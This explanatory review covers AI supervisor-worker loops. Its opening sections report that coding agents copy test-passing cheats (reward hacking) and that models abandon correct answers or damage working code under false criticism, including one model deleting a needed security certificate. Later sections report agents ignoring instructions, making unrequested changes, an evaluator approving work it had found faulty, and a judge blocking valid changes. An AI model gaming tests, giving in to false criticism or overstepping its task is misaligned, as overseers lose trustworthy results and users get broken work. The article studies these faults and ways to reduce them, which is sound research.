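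When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents then moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. On that problem, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of those that had started the first problem with an empty record.

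Vaid then added an AI reviewer that read each submission. It approved only one of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them (34%) cheated too. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows the next agent how to pass the test. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help.

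Most of these experiments involve teammates, but one condition resembles a retry loop. When Vaid showed agents an accepted cheat and presented it as their own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 used it again. Agents may also start cheating without an example. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not receive that message.

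These rates would probably be much lower on ordinary tasks, where an honest program can pass. About 80% of the agents also ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, but that may not hold for other Claude models or settings. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating spreads between coding agents. Vaid notes that in that paper's tests, Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

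### Giving up right answers

A worker can also satisfy a supervisor by accepting criticism that is wrong. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) gave seven models an argument for a wrong option after the models had answered a multiple-choice question correctly. With reasoning modes off, Llama 3.1 8B gave up 97.3% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 gave up 23.4%, and the most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, gave up 17.5%.

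Agents can do more damage because they act on the criticism. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) blamed 14 recent models' correct work for problems it hadn't caused. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged its work in 12.5% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 19.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 48.2% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 60.1%. In one run, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for an error. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate even though it had recognized that the site needed it for secure connections and that no replacement existed.

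Within a single conversation, false alarms did little harm to Cuadron and Gupta's coding agents, which could run their code and see that it worked. Mao and colleagues deliberately made the deciding facts unavailable to their agent, so it could only keep its work and ask for evidence. False criticism therefore seems most dangerous when the worker cannot check it.

How often a model changes its answer doesn't show whether it gives in too easily. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) challenged models on arithmetic questions with known answers. Under most of the polite challenges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed new calculations in 70% to 91% of its replies, and at least 84% of those replies ended with the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing any work. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Haiku gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, so a supervisor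 that challenged every answer would harm Haiku, though it would help Sonnet.

The supervisor can reduce the damage by giving better reasons. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a bare request to revise lowered accuracy on school maths problems from 88% to 69%. With a report from a well-informed judge, accuracy was 86%, still below the original 88%.

### What reduces these faults

An outside check is the most direct protection if the worker can't see or change it. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell to nearly zero, but performance on the normal tasks fell too. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them restored performance and prevented tampering, but agents could still exploit the tests in other ways. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The tests must also be correct, because the cheating in both studies began with a faulty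 test.

Hiding the criteria from the worker is generally harder to justify, because critiques that used the criteria were far more useful in Yen and colleagues' experiment. A reasonable compromise is to tell the worker what the work must achieve but keep some of the test cases or the judge's scoring details private. For example, the prompt-rewriting program did not legitimately need information about which words raised its score.

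The evidence on supervisors that haven't seen earlier rounds is mixed. Pan and colleagues' second judge was more accurate without the conversation, and *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate work more favorably when it appears as their own earlier turn than in a new context. But a supervisor without the history can't detect contradictions between rounds. Xu and colleagues' auditor marked 51% of GPT-4o's rounds as deceptive when it judged single steps and 64% when it had the full record. A designer could use a fresh supervisor to accept or reject each attempt and a separate auditor to read the whole history, but neither study tested that combination.

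The evidence for short retry budgets is weaker. Pan and colleagues' readers saw most of the improvement in the first round, and repeated submissions increased cheating in ImpossibleBench by five percentage points. Letting agents flag a task as faulty and leave the loop had a much larger effect. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

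Mao and colleagues told agents to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. This reduced damage to right answers from 42% of runs to 13% for the two models tested. However, every criticism in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored them all would have scored perfectly.

*Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models on both valid and mistaken criticism. The models recorded their main claims, the supporting evidence and their confidence, then used this record to decide how to respond to the criticism. The table shows results for 100 reviews of reports and calculations.

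| When the worker wrote its record | Correct drafts spoiled | Flawed drafts fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 41 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| After reading the criticism | 34 of 75 | 24 of 25 |
| Before reading the criticism | 9 of 75 | 23 of 25 |

The timing mattered much more than the record itself. Telling a model to stand firm was a poor substitute, because stronger wording also made it reject more valid corrections. But an early record can preserve a mistake. On financial questions, smaller models often began with a wrong calculation, and keeping it after a helpful hint lowered their accuracy.

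## Records from systems in use

Companies that run supervised loops on real work collect far more data than the experiments above, but most have no control group. If a supervisor corrects an agent and the agent then succeeds, the logs can't show whether it would have succeeded anyway. *Loop Engineering* (2026), an account of coding agents working on one commercial product, states this limit unusually clearly. It makes no causal claim about productivity, quality or cost, because the developers didn't assign tasks at random or compare similar work done without the system. Larger companies have made bigger claims, but of the five systems described here, only Meta's had a control group on live work.

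### Wink's recoveries and its live test

*Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor of the same name that watches Meta's internal coding agents. At fixed intervals, Wink reads the whole run so far, including the agent's reasoning, while the agent keeps working. If it detects a fault, it adds a short list of dos and don'ts, hidden from the user, to the agent's conversation. In one run, the user had asked for a thorough code review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code by hand. Wink told it to call the tool, and the agent did.

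Nanda and colleagues drew up categories of misbehavior from runs that users had disliked, then looked for them in about 42,800 ordinary runs. Agents failed to follow instructions in 16% of the runs, kept making faulty tool calls in 14%, made changes nobody had asked for in 7%, and got stuck in loops in 5%. About 29% of runs had at least one of these faults. The newer Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Sonnet 4.5 but looped more often.

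Nanda and colleagues report that agents recovered in 90.9% of the 5,194 runs with one intervention and 79.1% of the 5,360 runs with several. A model judge read the 15 steps after an intervention and counted a recovery if the fault didn't return and the agent made clear progress.

The way the runs were sorted inflates the 90.9% recovery rate. If a first correction fails, Wink often sends a second, which moves the run out of the one-intervention group, so the runs that remain there are mostly successes. The recovery rate across both groups is 84.9%. False alarms can also count as recoveries, because an agent that never had a fault won't show one after the correction. Some agents recovered before a delayed correction arrived. In a hand check of some tens of runs, about one in seven of the recoveries the judge reported wasn't real, although the judge also counted unclear cases as failures.

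Two comparisons show a smaller effect. In the first, Nanda and colleagues ran the detector on two sets of live runs and sent corrections in only one. The detector found misbehavior in 18.6% of its checks without corrections and 15.1% with them, a relative drop of less than a fifth. This drop understates how often corrections work, because a correction can't undo the first fault in a run. The result is less certain than its p-value (0.00003) suggests, because the calculation treated every check as independent. Each run had about five checks, and the detector reread the same history each time.

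The second comparison lasted 15 days, with Wink switched on for half of the live traffic. Failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07% of all calls. Sessions used 5.3% fewer tokens, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These are averages over all sessions, including many with nothing to correct. If engineers normally stepped in equally often in every run, and the whole reduction came from the 29% of runs with a fault, they would have stepped in about 14% less often in those runs, which would be useful but far below 90%.

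None of these measures shows whether the finished code was correct. *Cadence* (2026), a later monitor for coding agents, was tested on this. On 300 software tasks from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark, two different agents solved more tasks with Cadence than with the other monitors in the comparison. Cadence offers advice when a run is going reasonably well. After severe misbehavior, it gives replacement instructions and then checks that run more often.

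Wink's failures are much like those in the experiments. Nanda and colleagues read a sample of runs that hadn't recovered and found that the agent had ignored the correction in 37% of them. Yen and colleagues' workers also often made none of the changes requested in the feedback.

### Proofs that passed the verifier

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, Google DeepMind's agent for research mathematics. One part of the agent writes a proof, a second, the verifier, checks it, and a third revises it, until the verifier approves or the loop reaches a preset limit. As in DeepSeekMath-V2, the verifier is a language model that reads ordinary mathematical prose, not a formal proof checker.

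Feng and colleagues found that a model finds flaws it had missed when it reads its finished answer without the thinking that produced it. They suggest that a long trace may lend misleading support to a wrong answer. FutureSearch's *How to Debug AI Agents by Analyzing Their Own Traces with LLMs* describes a similar problem: when an agent wrote that it had found the right answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often accepted the claim, even when instructed to be sceptical. These results seem to conflict with Xu and Gao's finding that judges did much worse without the worker's reasoning. But a verifier loses little by not seeing the thinking behind a proof, because the proof already contains its argument, whereas an agent's list of actions may leave out the mistaken belief behind them.

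Feng, Trinh and colleagues (*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, 2026) ran Aletheia on 700 problems posed by Paul Erdős and listed as open in a public database. Mathematicians then checked the answers that the verifier had accepted.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the verifier let through | 212 |
| Answers the mathematicians could mark right or wrong | 200 |
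| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |

The verifier had passed all 200 answers, but 137 of them (68.5%) had fundamental flaws. In terms of the ceiling formula, an accepted answer was technically right 31.5% of the time. Nobody graded the 488 problems for which Aletheia returned no answer, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. The verifier still saved a great deal of work, because the team couldn't have read 700 answers. Aletheia ran for a week in early December 2025, and a first screening by people took until about December 21.

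The 50 answers that were correct but missed the point failed in a different way. Aletheia tended to interpret ambiguous problems in whatever way made them easiest to answer. The prompt was partly at fault because it didn't include the database's conventions for technical terms. In one case, Aletheia solved a problem exactly as Erdős had written it, and a proof checker would also have accepted the proof, but outside experts found that Erdős had misstated his question.

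The verifier also missed bad citations. Web search mostly stopped Aletheia from inventing papers, but the system still sometimes cited real papers for results they didn't contain. Aletheia also couldn't establish that a result was new. Of the 13 meaningful answers, eight were already in the literature, and the experts judged none of the other five enough for a research paper by itself. Searching the literature and settling what each problem meant took the team longer than anything else.

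Feng and colleagues compared Aletheia with Deep Think, a system built on the same base model. Deep Think solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems with about twice the computation. The 13 problems were chosen because Aletheia had solved them, which weakens this result as evidence for the loop. A second run of Aletheia might also have missed some. A fairer test used 30 olympiad-style problems that were not selected this way. Aletheia scored 95.1%, ahead of Deep Think at every level of computation tested. This comparison covers the whole system, so the gain could have come from revision, discarding bad answers or better prompts.

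Results improved in February 2026, when the team entered FirstProof, a set of ten research questions from working mathematicians. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026), two versions of the agent each answered the same six questions and returned nothing for the other four. A majority of experts judged 9 of the 12 answers right, including at least one for each of the six questions. Experts disagreed about one of the nine, which five of seven accepted. The higher success rate could come from newer models, a better loop or different questions.

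The team had also added a check in which Gemini 3 Deep Think reviewed each answer Aletheia approved and labelled it correct, wrong or fixable. This check rejected one answer and revised another that it had labelled fixable. The experts found a critical flaw in the revised proof, which used a property of the Euler characteristic (a number describing a shape) without the conditions that make it hold. The other version of the agent solved that question, but someone still had to work out which proof was correct, and the researchers admit that they used their own expertise to pick the preferred answers. For a user without that expertise, the system would be less reliable than its score of six out of ten suggests.

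Feng and colleagues give no dollar costs for FirstProof. The question with the flawed proof took about ten times as much computation as any they had previously recorded, partly because its answers needed more rounds before the verifier accepted them.

### Evaluators in long software projects

*Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes how an engineer at Anthropic built whole applications with three agents. A planner turns a short request into a specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running application as a user would. The evaluator scores the work on several criteria, and if any score falls below its threshold, the generator gets a detailed list of faults. Before the generator writes each part, it and the evaluator agree on what to test. For one part of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria.

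The engineer compared this system with a single agent on the game-making program. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, while the three-agent version was playable, with some rough edges. The three-agent system cost more than 20 times as much, $200 compared with $9 according to Reliable Data Engineering's *The Engineer Who Made Claude Build a DAW in 4 Hours* (2026). The comparison covers one run of each system, and the planner had expanded the request into 16 features, so it can't isolate the evaluator's effect. It also doesn't show what 20 single-agent attempts would have produced for about the same money.

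The post's detailed observations are more useful than its headline comparison. At first, the evaluator found real faults, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times before its judgments were reasonable. Even then, it missed bugs in features it hadn't explored. Most untrained supervisors in the error-finding tests also tended to approve too much.

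In a related project on web design, the generator went through 5 to 15 rounds of feedback, and the engineer often preferred a middle version to the last one. The generator's first designs, made before any feedback from the evaluator, were better than those made without the grading criteria. Guidance in the first prompt had helped Aphale and Singh's robot programs in the same way.

When a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, became available, the engineer moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The evaluator was no longer needed for tasks the model could handle alone but still helped with harder ones, as the break-even formula would predict. While the agents built a music program, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and later that the record button didn't record anything. That run took about four hours and cost $124.

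*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) gives a comparable account from OpenAI. Its Codex agents review one another's code and revise it until every agent reviewer is satisfied, and human review is optional. In five months, three engineers used the system to merge about 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. The software has hundreds of internal users, which is some evidence that it works. But the time estimate has no control group, and merged changes may still be incorrect, particularly if repeated revision can lead reviewers to approve faulty code.

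The team also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, because agents had been copying weak patterns from the existing code. It later automated that job too. Cuadron and Gupta's agents on BOBA-Bench likewise did worse when they had to build on their own undetected mistakes.

In Spotify's system, Honk, the supervisor mainly checks for work that nobody asked for. *Background Coding Agents* (2025) explains that the agent's code first has to build and pass its tests, and then a model compares the change with the original request. Over thousands of sessions, this judge vetoed about a quarter, and the agent corrected itself in half of those. Spotify hadn't evaluated the judge, so these figures don't show how many vetoes were justified. If an agent removed a useful change to satisfy a mistaken judge, that would also count as a correction.

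The judge's later history suggests that false alarms were a problem. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026), a report of a talk by two Spotify engineers, says the company found the judge too rigid because it blocked valid changes. By then, Honk was producing 1,000 merged pull requests every ten days, and Spotify had removed the judge, according to the engineering blog Tech Trenches.

### Retrying, stopping and asking a person

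The five systems give their supervisors very different evidence and limits.

| System | What the supervisor reads | What it can do | Retry limit | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wink | The whole run so far | Send instructions during the run | None given | The engineer using the agent |
| Aletheia | The finished proof | Approve it or request a revision | Preset, number not given | Mathematicians |
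| Anthropic's application builder | The running application | Score it and list faults | 5 to 15 rounds for web designs | The engineer |
| OpenAI's Codex loop | The proposed code | Comment until satisfied | None given | Other agents, with people optional |
| Spotify's Honk, before it lost its judge | The code change and the request | Veto the change | Three retries, according to Tech Trenches | Tests, then engineers |

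None of these records compares different retry limits. The best figures still come from BOBA-Bench, where failure notices after the fourth round led to few further fixes. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak offers starting values for new systems but calls them personal defaults rather than measured effects.

Under Jarmak's firmest rule, a worker's own report can only make its work ready for checking, and independent evidence is needed to establish whether it is finished. Honk followed this rule by running the build and tests before asking a model to evaluate the work. It also showed the agent only the relevant errors from the test output. Lopopolo's team goes further and writes error messages with instructions for fixing the fault. Both approaches fit the BOBA-Bench results on naming the failing tests.

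The evidence also has to apply to the version being judged. Jarmak recommends recording which version a checker examined and giving each corrected version a new identity, so that an old verdict can't be applied to it. This matters in a retry loop because a revision can break something that used to work.

Repeated identical failures are a good reason to stop early. Wink treats three similar tool calls in a row as a sign of a loop, and an ordinary program can make that comparison without a language model. The program could also compare each new submission and error message with the last, which would have caught many of Qwen3 Coder Flash's wasted rounds in Yen and colleagues' experiment. After a match, the loop could restart without the failed attempt or hand the task to a person. Jarmak draws a related distinction between failures that warrant another attempt and those that should end the attempts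 and be handled under whatever policy governs the task.

A designer should also test the loop with only the signals it will have in use. Huang and colleagues' answer-key experiments show how much difference this makes, but the problem can be harder to notice in a company. When Spotify described Honk, the system's build and test checks ran only on Linux, while Spotify's iPhone applications needed Apple's operating system. Results from software that could be checked on Linux would be weak evidence of how well the loop would work on the iPhone applications.

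People are most useful where more checking by a model won't settle the question. Lopopolo's agents ask for help only when a task needs human judgment. Aletheia can stop without returning a solution, which Feng and colleagues value because experts have little time to read wrong proofs. Aletheia also gave 50 correct answers to unintended questions. A mathematician could have clarified some of these problems before Aletheia used any computation on them, so it may help to ask a person earlier as well. But asking can delay the work. Wink's corrections sometimes made an agent stop and wait for its user, even when the correction was justified.

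A company can test whether its own supervisor helps by copying Wink's first comparison. For a random share of runs, the supervisor records its feedback but doesn't send it. Engineers can then compare the finished work from both groups, preferably without knowing which runs received the feedback. To test whether the content of the feedback matters, they would need a third group in which each rejection triggers a blind retry. None of these companies has reported trying that.
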